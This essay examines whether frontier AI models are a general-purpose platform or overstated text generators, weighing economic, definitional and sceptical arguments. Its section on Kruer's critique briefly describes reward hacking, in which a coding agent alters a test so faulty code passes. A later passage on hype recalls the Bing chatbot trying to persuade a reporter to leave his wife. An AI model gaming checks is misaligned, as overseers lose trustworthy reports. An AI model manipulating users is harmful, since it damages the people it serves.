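# Frontier AI as a general-purpose platform or an overstated chatbot: the arguments and the evidence

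## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time, and a few companies train them at very large cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI as the main U.S. developers. It adds that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are improving quickly and that many come from China.

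Most people encounter frontier models as chatbots, and people who follow the field disagree sharply about what these models are and what effect they will have. Some see a general machine intelligence that economies and governments will come to depend on. Others see a program that produces plausible text, promoted by a sales campaign. A third group expects AI to matter a great deal, but slowly, because institutions change slowly. The first two groups, which are central to most public arguments, often talk past each other because "AI is a general-purpose platform" combines several claims that need different evidence.

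### From text prediction to agents

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the basic training step, in which the network guesses the missing last word of a stretch of text and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable next time. Over billions of repetitions, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and methods, because all of these help the network guess the word.

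Developers call this stage pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may add three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

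Further training changes what the model tends to produce. Developers can train it on chosen examples or reward outputs that people prefer. They can also reward outputs that a computer can check, such as the answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. This last method pushes the weights towards words that lead to correct results, whether or not those words were the most likely continuation. "Text predictor" therefore describes a base model exactly but a finished model only in part. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power when answering and helps most in mathematics, coding and science.

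An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. To fix a bug in a program, for example, software around the model gives it the goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes a request to open a file, and the software opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then writes a change and requests a test run. If the test fails, the software adds the error message to the input and the loop continues.

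This is why "chatbot" describes one way of using a model and not the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Another company can connect its own software to a developer's model and sell, say, a customer-service product under its own name. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, in *The Model Is The Message*, made a similar point in 2022, when the models were far weaker. They argued that the technique behind language models was also the key to systems for image synthesis, drug discovery and robotics, and they wrote of language becoming "cognitive infrastructure". (Agüera y Arcas is a Google vice president.)

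The chat window can also lead people to overestimate the model. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that turn-taking and the pronoun "I" encourage users to imagine a mind that isn't there. People did the same in 1966 with ELIZA, a chatbot that ran on a short list of rules.

As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Carollo and colleagues cite that solution as a sign that AI is speeding up research. The models also find serious security flaws in widely used software that human experts had missed. They still fail at some things that most people find easy.

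Evidence on this subject goes out of date fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February and draws on work from before December 2025. It lists multi-day projects and mathematics that needs new insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do.

### What the main terms mean

Economists mean something specific by a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a paper that appeared in its journal version in 1995, gave the idea three marks:

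- wide diffusion: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy;
- continued improvement: it keeps getting better, and usually cheaper;
- further invention: it prompts new products and methods in the sectors that use it.

The marks reinforce one another. Better electric motors made it worthwhile to redesign factories, and redesigned factories created demand for better motors. Such a loop can raise growth for decades, whereas an ordinary invention raises it only once.

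Carollo and colleagues restate the three marks and judge that AI appears to have all of them. Improvement looks the most secure. They cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. For further invention they point to coding assistants, search tools and chips. Diffusion seems to me the weakest mark so far

, because they also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. (Economists shorten the term to "GPT", which has no connection with the name of OpenAI's models.)

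"General-purpose AI" means only that a model or system can perform a variety of tasks, which laboratory tests can establish. Whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends on what firms and inventors do with it over many years.

A platform is a product on which other people and firms build their own products, as software companies do with a phone's operating system. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that treating AI as a product, platform or infrastructure leads to contradictory regulation, because some advanced systems have become centres of power in their own right. This objection is about which existing laws AI regulation should copy, and it doesn't settle whether other firms build on frontier models.

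Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, but definitions differ enough that the choice between them can decide the argument. In *VET*, the computer scientist Morris (2026) defines it as AI that can meet or surpass human performance across nearly all tasks. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California San Diego that four scholars there, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each, at the level of an individual person. No individual does nearly all tasks well, so a system could meet this lower standard but not Morris's.

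Total factor productivity is output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. Economists find its growth by subtraction:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Suppose output and capital both grow by 3%, labour grows by 1%, and capital earns a third of income. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points for total factor productivity. A company building a data centre adds to output during construction whether or not its models prove useful, but total factor productivity rises only if the economy gets more out of the same workers and equipment.

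### Four claims in one

With these terms in place, the disputed claim splits into four:

- The generality claim: one system can do most kinds of cognitive work. The relevant evidence is performance across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones and ones with no clear test of success.
- The platform claim: other people and firms build on the system. Here the evidence is who pays for access, what they make with it, and how much they would lose without it.
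- The economic claim: the system changes the size or shape of economies. Changes in size appear in output and total factor productivity, and changes in shape appear in which jobs, firms and sectors grow.
- The power claim: the system changes power between states. What counts is whether a country with better models gains something that its rivals cannot soon match.

The generality claim has to be about a particular model because, as Bender points out, the label "AI" covers separate systems such as protein-structure predictors, Go programs, face matchers and chatbots. Grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly, but one program's success with proteins is no evidence about another program. This point does not apply to a single language model that writes software, proves theorems and answers legal questions. Bender's argument against the generality of such a model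 is that language models only manipulate the form of language.

Each claim can be true without the next. Electricity had all three marks of a general-purpose technology and remade economies, though it does no cognitive work at all. A system could also be intelligent and little used. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. The models were as capable as they had been that morning, and no customer could build on them. (Anthropic has since released later versions.)

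Wide use of a technology doesn't always bring quick growth. In *General purpose technologies* (2005), the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau compared the American electrification era, which they date from 1894 to 1930, with the information technology era from 1971. Firms adopted both technologies widely, yet productivity growth slowed at the start of both eras. So weak productivity figures in the first years of AI would show neither that the models are poor nor that a boom is coming.

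A technology that every major state adopts at the same pace could enrich them all without changing their relative power. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, transformed relations between states but had little direct effect on most industries.

The claims support one another to some degree. For instance, a system that can do many kinds of work is easier to sell to many kinds of firm. But the step from one claim to the next needs its own evidence, and careful writers sometimes skip it. Morris treats AI's recent successes in mathematics as a hint that it will affect society sooner than sceptics of rapid change expect. However, a mathematical proof is unusually easy to check, and it needs no regulator's approval or new staff training before it counts. Morris's own example of self-driving cars suggests slower change. They have a better safety record than human drivers, but public attitudes, regulation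 and infrastructure have still slowed their spread.

### Who accepts which claim

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence, judged by the standard people apply to one another. They treat profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it, so their argument does not depend on the other three claims.

Bender holds that chatbots are a parlour trick, which companies use to sell a wide range of unrelated and often unreliable products.

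Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among those who believe AI will transform economies within a few years. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* gives his estimate that "powerful AI" is one or two years away.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expected transformative economic effects to take decades. They also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and still emphasise slow institutional change.

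| Position | Generality | Platform | Economy | Power between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already general | Yes | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Overstated text generators | No | Firms do build on it, often on false promises | Changes its shape, mainly by devaluing work | In part, through corporate power and talk of an arms race |
| Rapid transformation | Yes, now or soon | Yes | Yes, within years | Usually yes |
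| Institutions set the pace | Not in a humanlike sense | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Depends on how well each country puts AI to use |

Two of these positions share the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology but differ on how fast change will come over the next ten years, so that premise cannot settle the dispute between them.

Morris sorts the debate differently, into Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, partly by whether a speaker thinks AI is good or bad. Hype and Doom mostly share a row in the table above, because both expect very capable systems soon but differ over whether to welcome them. Morris also sees a conflict within Denial, the group that includes Bender, because its members call AI ineffective but fear that society will adopt it too quickly. This conflict largely disappears once the claims are separated, since an employer can replace translators with a system that translates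 worse, and a government can spend heavily on a race for a technology that disappoints.

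## The case that frontier models already have general intelligence

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in Noema that artificial general intelligence was already here. GPT-4 was then the strongest model, and the models that now make the claim plausible did not yet exist. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was crude but the first true example of its kind.

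The version people now argue about is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), which appeared in Nature in February 2026 and drew replies within days. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence comes in degrees, with no sharp threshold. It requires breadth across fields and depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like make-up.
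3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk, act and solve problems. Nobody looks inside their heads first.
4. Frontier language models now talk and solve problems with comparable breadth and depth.
5. So, unless we hold machines to a stricter standard than people, we should credit the models with general intelligence too.

Philosophers call the reasoning in step 3 inference to the best explanation. You cannot directly observe whether a colleague understands statistics, but if she solves one unfamiliar problem after another, the best explanation is that she does.

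The philosopher Kenny Easwaran questions Step 1 in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Alan Turing showed that one machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied this idea of universality to intelligence. People may just have the mix of abilities that their lives required. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that if human-level intelligence is such a mix, then AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

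This does not refute the argument, because the argument is conditional. Johnson quotes Chen's claim about large language models (LLMs): "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". If human intelligence is a patchwork, the claim becomes that the models have a comparable patchwork, which is more modest and easier to defend. But that modest claim is a poor fit for the term "AGI", which the article also uses, because many people, as *Turing cycles* points out, use the term interchangeably with superintelligence.

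The definition is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) objects that this is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that takes intelligence. He adds that the definition is too loose to separate intelligence from mimicry, just as "a yellow metal" is too loose to separate gold from pyrite. Chen and colleagues rely instead on clear cases, such as that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not. This is a reasonable way to begin, since people identified gold for thousands of years before they had any chemistry. But they also mistook pyrite for gold, so clear cases can't rule out a good imitation.

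### What the models have done

Johnson describes three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the one before:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

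In February, Chen and colleagues judged that frontier models had reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They did not require the superhuman level for general intelligence, since hardly any person reaches it. Models have since solved famous mathematical problems, so it is now debatable whether they have reached even that level, at least in mathematics.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known result at the lowest level. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature article.) Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was statistically no different from how often they chose the people it was up against. They chose ELIZA, a chatbot from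 1966, 23% of the time.

The 73% is an odd kind of success, because a perfect imitation would score 50%, with judges only able to guess. At 73%, judges had noticed some difference but mistaken it for a sign that the model was the human. GPT-4.5 also needed instructions to play a particular sort of person, and without them its score fell to 36%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), questions how well the test measures intelligence.

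*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finnish, a language and culture in which the researchers had expected a model to struggle. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to identify the machine, but it suggests that the earlier result was not limited to English.

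Critics have concentrated on the Turing test, and Feser thinks the whole case rests on it. This seems unfair, because the argument places the test in its lowest tier of evidence. Instructions to sound human do not help a model find the right answer to an olympiad problem.

A better criticism is that high test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that companies increasingly train models on test questions or close imitations of them, so high scores reveal little about how models handle unfamiliar work. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the material. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that the available tests do not cover everything general intelligence requires, so better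 scores cannot show that a system has it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted the models' early proofs of open problems in mathematics, partly because some of those problems had remained unsolved only because they were obscure. That objection doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem. Still, mathematics is one field, and its results are unusually easy to check. Step 4 of the argument depends on how far the models' breadth extends beyond fields like this, which needs wider testing.

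### Objections about bodies, understanding, prediction and agency

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, some in only a few sentences. The answers vary a good deal in quality.

One objection is that intelligence requires a body. Proponents reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, considers the Hawking comparison illegitimate because Hawking had a body and directed his own life. Conner thinks the serious version of the objection is that a general intelligence has to act, see what happens and adjust. The alien example doesn't answer this, but AI agents partly do, since a coding agent that responds to a failed test is adjusting to the results of its own actions, even if its environment consists of files.

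Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do but then treats counting physical tasks as a bias. The simplest fix is to limit the claim to intellectual work, which most of the evidence is about.

Other critics say the models understand nothing, because they have only words about the world and no model of it. Chen and colleagues answer that a system has a world model if it can work out how things would have gone under other conditions. For example, a system passes this test if it correctly says that a glass that broke when dropped would have survived a fall onto carpet. Ali Hasan objects at Daily Nous that this ignores John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese gives good Chinese answers by following a rule book.

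The answer settles by definition a question that researchers can investigate. They can search a trained network for an internal pattern that tracks, for instance, the positions of pieces on a game board, then alter the pattern and see whether the output changes to match. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commenter who has co-written reviews of this research cites work both for and against the idea that models use systematic world models to produce their answers. On current evidence, whether they do probably depends on which part of the world is being modeled.

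Models have solved truly new problems, including Olympiad problems, which organisers write afresh each year, and open problems that had no published solutions to copy. This is contrary to the "stochastic parrot" objection, according to which models merely predict text by recombining patterns from their training data, without understanding, and so must fail on such problems.

Some philosophers put the objection more carefully and say that models only interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between examples they have seen. The same commenter at Leiter Reports doubts that it still helps to distinguish this from going beyond the examples, because a model's input has so many dimensions that almost anything new falls outside the region they cover. Researchers have also found small circuits inside the networks that carry out recognisable procedures. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier appearance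 of the current word and copies whatever followed it. It works on invented words too, so the model cannot simply be recalling a phrase from training.

Another popular retort is that people are stochastic parrots too. The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton makes it in a talk for Antikythera, the research programme he directs. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (also a Google executive) offer the scientific version, the hypothesis that brains evolved to predict their surroundings and the effects of their own actions. If it is true, a system that works by prediction can still be intelligent, though prediction alone isn't enough to show intelligence, since weather models also predict.

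Chen and colleagues concede that the models do not set their own goals and usually act only when a user starts a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it did nothing else. Conner replies that *general* intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments.

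Achieving goals and choosing them are different abilities, and the Legg–Hutter definition of intelligence is about achieving them. An employee who carries out other people's projects brilliantly is still intelligent. AI agents already pursue assigned goals over many steps. How reliably they do so over weeks, outside software, matters more to this dispute than whether they choose their own goals.

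The weakest answer may be the one to the objection that models need vast amounts of text to learn, while children pick up concepts from a few examples. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took one year. That is true, but general intelligence is partly the ability to master new games. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who are on the same side, admit that what a model picks up during a conversation lasts only while the conversation stays in its input, and its weights do not change. A person who forgot each day's work overnight could still be very clever, but few people would call that person's abilities general.

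### Does a known mechanism explain the intelligence away?

In a one-paragraph reply, *AI and the human mind*, also published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison between people and models is unequal. We do not fully understand what produces human thought, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation for people's intelligent behaviour. But people built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. Vannacci argues that this principle already explains what the models do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. On this view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

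This does not defeat the inference, for two reasons. First, developers can know how they trained a network without knowing how it solves a problem. Leon Bergen says of the systems, in Johnson, that "we do not understand why we were successful". Second, a model that proves a theorem and a model that fails to are both optimised to predict text, so that description cannot explain why only one succeeds.

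Also, no machine could meet Vannacci's standard, because a computer's mechanism fully accounts for whatever it does. If brains are physical systems, the same is true of them, and by this standard a finished neuroscience would show that people had never been intelligent. The sensible conclusion is that explaining behavior by its mechanism doesn't rule out explaining it by intelligence. One can correctly explain a chess program's move by the electricity in its circuits or by the threat to its queen.

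The more modest claim that intelligence is not simply good behaviour does survive. The philosopher Tim Maudlin supports it by imagining a look-up table that pairs every possible opening of a conversation with a good reply. A machine that merely consulted the table would converse well but have no intelligence. Such a table could never exist, because even conversations of 1,000 characters, in an alphabet of 30 symbols, would need about 10 to the power of 1,477 entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms. Maudlin regards the size as irrelevant, and he is right about the definition of intelligence. But the size matters a great deal as evidence about real models. A real model is far too small to be such a table, so it must produce its answers in some more compact way.

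Maudlin also argues in the Daily Nous discussion that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. Similarly, a short chat is good evidence of a stranger's intelligence because we already know a lot about people, but it is weaker evidence of intelligence in a system trained on an enormous quantity of human writing.

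The stricter standard for machines requires more evidence, of kinds that would be hard to produce by imitation. It is therefore not mere prejudice, though Chen and colleagues sometimes imply that it is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an example in which researchers asked people and models to judge how reliable various news sources were. The verdicts often matched, but where evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. The critics present this as a difference in underlying process, and it may well be one. But the researchers found it by looking more closely at behaviour, which is the method Chen and colleagues recommend.

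Feser would accept none of this, because his objection is conceptual. He argues that computers can only simulate thought, just as a stage magician can only simulate magic, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. On this view, no performance could count as evidence that a computer thinks. The analogy is weak because a model that proves a theorem produces a real proof, whereas a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half. Feser may still be right that nothing in the machine grasps the theorem, but that would reveal little about what the machine can do.

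### Machine intelligence as infrastructure

Chen and colleagues ask about individual models, while Bratton, who also works at the University of California San Diego, thinks that intelligence belongs to larger systems. He writes about planetary-scale computation, which he describes in an essay republished by Long Now as an artificial crust of satellites, cities and networks that the Earth has grown in the last century.

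His book *The Stack*, first published in 2016, divides this crust into six layers. Bratton, in *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation’s Next Phase*, brings them up to date:

- Earth: the minerals and energy that computing consumes.
- Cloud: the platforms that take over some functions of states, while states become more like platforms.
- City: urban life as phones, sensors and logistics organise it.
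- Address: the systems that give each object or event an identity that computers can find.
- Interface: the screens and other surfaces through which users act.
- User: anything that can send purposeful signals through an interface, whether a person, an algorithm or a tree with a sensor on it.

An AI agent counts as a user in this scheme whether or not it has a mind, and Bratton expects such users to far outnumber people. Antikythera's *Agentworld x The Superdark Factory* invites readers to imagine eight billion human minds alongside a trillion human-level AI minds.

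Bratton suggests that large models may become a public utility "around which industrial sectors organize", or cognitive infrastructure, the phrase he and Agüera y Arcas used in 2022. People design other systems to depend on infrastructure, so it is harder to drop than a product. Architects, for example, design tall buildings on the assumption that the lifts will have power. If models became infrastructure, people would design factories, delivery networks and city services to rely on a steady supply of machine judgement, and whether any single model thought like a person would be a side issue.

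He also usefully corrects a common reading of Turing. Turing offered his test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, meaning that a machine that passed would count as intelligent. Later readers treated it as a necessary condition, so that a machine that did not seem human could not be intelligent. On Turing's terms, GPT-4.5's score of 36% without a persona is not evidence against its intelligence.

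Bratton's claim that models "may become" a utility is hard to test as a forecast because it comes with no date or measure, and he calls *The Stack* a heuristic framework. His agreement with Agüera y Arcas is not independent support, since they write together and Antikythera published Agüera y Arcas's book with MIT Press. A utility also normally serves all customers on similar terms, so the US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in 2026 fits better with another of Bratton's ideas, "hemispherical stacks", in which the American, Chinese, Indian and European systems separate along political lines.

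### Intelligence without a price tag

Even if Chen and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that the models will make anyone richer, and they don't claim that it does. Quattrociocchi and colleagues find the low economic returns from AI hard to reconcile with general intelligence. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns.

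A model may have general intelligence and still produce little of economic value, as would a bright new employee with no access to the firm's files, no authority to act and no one to explain the job. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika ask how much money a person has to make to count as smart. They are objecting to definitions such as OpenAI's, which describes AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Because that definition requires economic performance, a system could fully meet Chen and colleagues' criteria and still fall well short of it.

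A system's intelligence is not a safe guide to its commercial value, or the reverse. An intelligent system may be too expensive, slow or unreliable for a firm to use, and firms have long profited from machines that understand nothing, such as the autopilots airlines use.

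## The case that frontier models are overstated text generators

The best-known sceptical argument begins with the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. Bender argues that it was a marketing term even then, because McCarthy and three co-applicants needed one label for a diverse set of problems, from programming languages to neural networks. They also wanted some distance from a neighbouring field, cybernetics. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and Bender complains that calling it a conjecture spared them from having to support it. That is a little harsh, since a lot of research starts from a conjecture. But the term did group unlike things from the start, partly to win funding.

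Bender thinks the term still makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible mind, and she and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the same argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to Inside Story's reviewer, they would prefer labels that describe what each system is for.

### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Bender separates three things that researchers mean when they describe a system as general:

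- It works on new data. Developers test this by keeping some examples out of training. A spam filter that catches next month's spam generalises in this sense.
- The recipe works for many tasks. The same type of algorithm can learn to label birds from one set of pictures and tumours from another, but each finished system does only its own task.
- It learns as flexibly as people do. Researchers who want this are looking for a "general learning algorithm".

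Bender treats the first two as ordinary parts of machine learning and objects to the third. Part of the problem is measurement. Researchers have taken the size of a dataset as a sign of generality, as with ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They have done the same with the variety of tasks in a test, as with SuperGLUE, a set of language exercises. They then claim that a good result shows "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding", which is far more than the test can support.

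Frontier models don't fit Bender's scheme well. A frontier model is a single trained system that does many jobs its developers never separately built it to do, which is the sort of generality people now argue about. It is more than a reusable recipe, because nobody trains a fresh copy for each task, but it learns less flexibly than a person, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. The scheme can cover this generality only if we stretch "new data" to include new kinds of work.

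Bender also recalls earlier rounds of overpromising in AI. The US government cut funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and the British government cut funding for AI research after another in 1973. The critics had good reason to be unimpressed by the systems of their time, but their reports were a poor guide to what later systems could do. Machine translation, for example, is now routine.

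### Specialised systems and general ones

Lumping different AI systems together does mislead people. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, which Nature published in August 2026, only forecasts weather. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (Agence France-Presse, November 2026) reported that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) reported that, up to 6 September, it had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days.

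Breast-cancer screening is a similar case. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in The Lancet, reporting a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

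Neither success is much evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. An investor who buys shares in a chatbot company because of the Swedish trial makes the mistake Bender describes. So does a critic who decides that screening software must be useless because a chatbot invented a legal citation. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that protesting against "AI" as a single thing unintentionally strengthens corporate hype, because the word does not refer to anything coherent.

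General models differ in that one system does many kinds of work. In *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026), Agence France-Presse reported that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. An engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had solved most of those on the list since mid-September. General models also write software. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used one, Anthropic's Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

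Bender could reply that such a model still has only one purpose, continuing text, and that its tasks look diverse only because people have turned them all into text. This reply has some merit. Programs, proofs and ciphers are all strings of symbols, and codebreakers have always exploited patterns in a message before they knew what it meant, so a system that handled only the form of language might do well at these tasks. But Bender would then be conceding most of what a customer cares about, since a great deal of paid work also arrives as text.

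### Three complaints that travel together

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell. The paper came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and much of it was about problems such as the energy that training consumes and the prejudice in collections of text too large for anyone to inspect.

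People who use the phrase now may be making any of three complaints:

1. The models do not understand what they produce.
2. The models do not work as well as companies advertise.
3. Talk of general intelligence serves the people who sell the models.

Evidence against one of these complaints does not refute the others. A pocket calculator works as advertised without understanding anything, and a drug company profits from praise of its drug whether or not the drug works. The solved ciphers therefore count against some versions of the complaint about performance, but they do not show that GPT-6 Astra understood what Napoleon's officers were writing about, and they have no bearing on who gains from the publicity.

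#### Understanding

Some sceptics have made this separation themselves. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) keep the parrot metaphor, but rather than asking whether language models work, they ask in what sense they work and who is harmed, including what people lose when they hand over their thinking and whose labour the models displace. They criticise both those who use the metaphor merely to counter hype and those who soften their criticism each time the models improve. An impressive new result would not undermine this position, but for the same reason the position offers little help in predicting what the models will be able to do.

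Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extend the complaint to everyday vocabulary. They hold that a chatbot doesn't answer questions, make things up or make mistakes, and they prefer the term "probabilistic automation systems". They worry that human-sounding words can hide a product's limits. Someone who thinks of a false answer as a slip may assume that the chatbot normally knows the right answer. Still, people need to distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones, and "the model made a mistake in line 40" does that without implying much about whether the model has a mind.

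#### Performance

Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, gives the most detailed recent argument that the models fall short of the claims made for them. Kruer accepts the mathematical results but objects that investors value the leading companies as if they had built, or were about to build, a replacement for most office workers, while the models still need laborious supervision on simple tasks.

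According to this argument, developers can train a model to do almost any specific task that has a clear measure of success, but small changes to a familiar task can make the model fail or lead to reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what anyone wanted. For example, a coding agent might alter a test so that a faulty program passes. Kruer thinks the only solution is for experts to write down exactly what counts as success.

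Specifying a task exactly and checking the result takes a lot of work, and can take far more than doing the task from an informal description. Kruer gives the example of processor design, where, anecdotally, a typical project has about three engineers who specify and check the chip for every one who designs it. In most fields, very few people know both the subject and how to write an exact specification. Pure mathematics is the best case, because the statement of a theorem is already an exact specification and it is very hard to get an invalid proof past Lean, a program that checks proofs.

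This is a good explanation of why models improved so quickly at mathematics, and it gives a reason to expect slower progress elsewhere. It only partly fits the ciphers, which don't need a formal specification because a wrong solution usually produces gibberish and a right one produces a readable letter. Plenty of other work is also easier to recognise as good than to define. Kruer's point about cost is strongest when even an expert can't quickly tell whether the result is right, as with a business strategy or a long research project.

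Kruer also observes that software firms still hire weak engineers who would score far below the models on standard tests. That does suggest the models can't simply take over an engineer's job. It could also reflect slow-moving employers, so it doesn't cleanly separate a weak product from a slow market. (Kruer thanks Claude Fable 5.1, among others, for comments on the post. There is no inconsistency in this, since a model can be a useful critic of a draft and still be unable to replace its writer.)

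#### Interests

The third complaint has the most direct evidence behind it. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied how ChatGPT and its rivals became objects of hype between November 2022 and August 2024. The material was the websites of six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures and 86 articles from The New York Times. Bareis identified four ingredients:

- Companies presented text generators as sources of knowledge. OpenAI's landing page invited users to "Ask me anything".
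- Journalists and users dwelt on uncanny behaviour, such as the Bing chatbot's attempt to persuade a reporter to leave his wife.
- News coverage turned competition between technology companies into a battle.
- Prominent people spoke of the technology as either an apocalypse or a near-religious calling.

The battle metaphor came more from The New York Times than from chief executives, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. This complicates the idea that sellers manufactured such talk, though they can still benefit from it.

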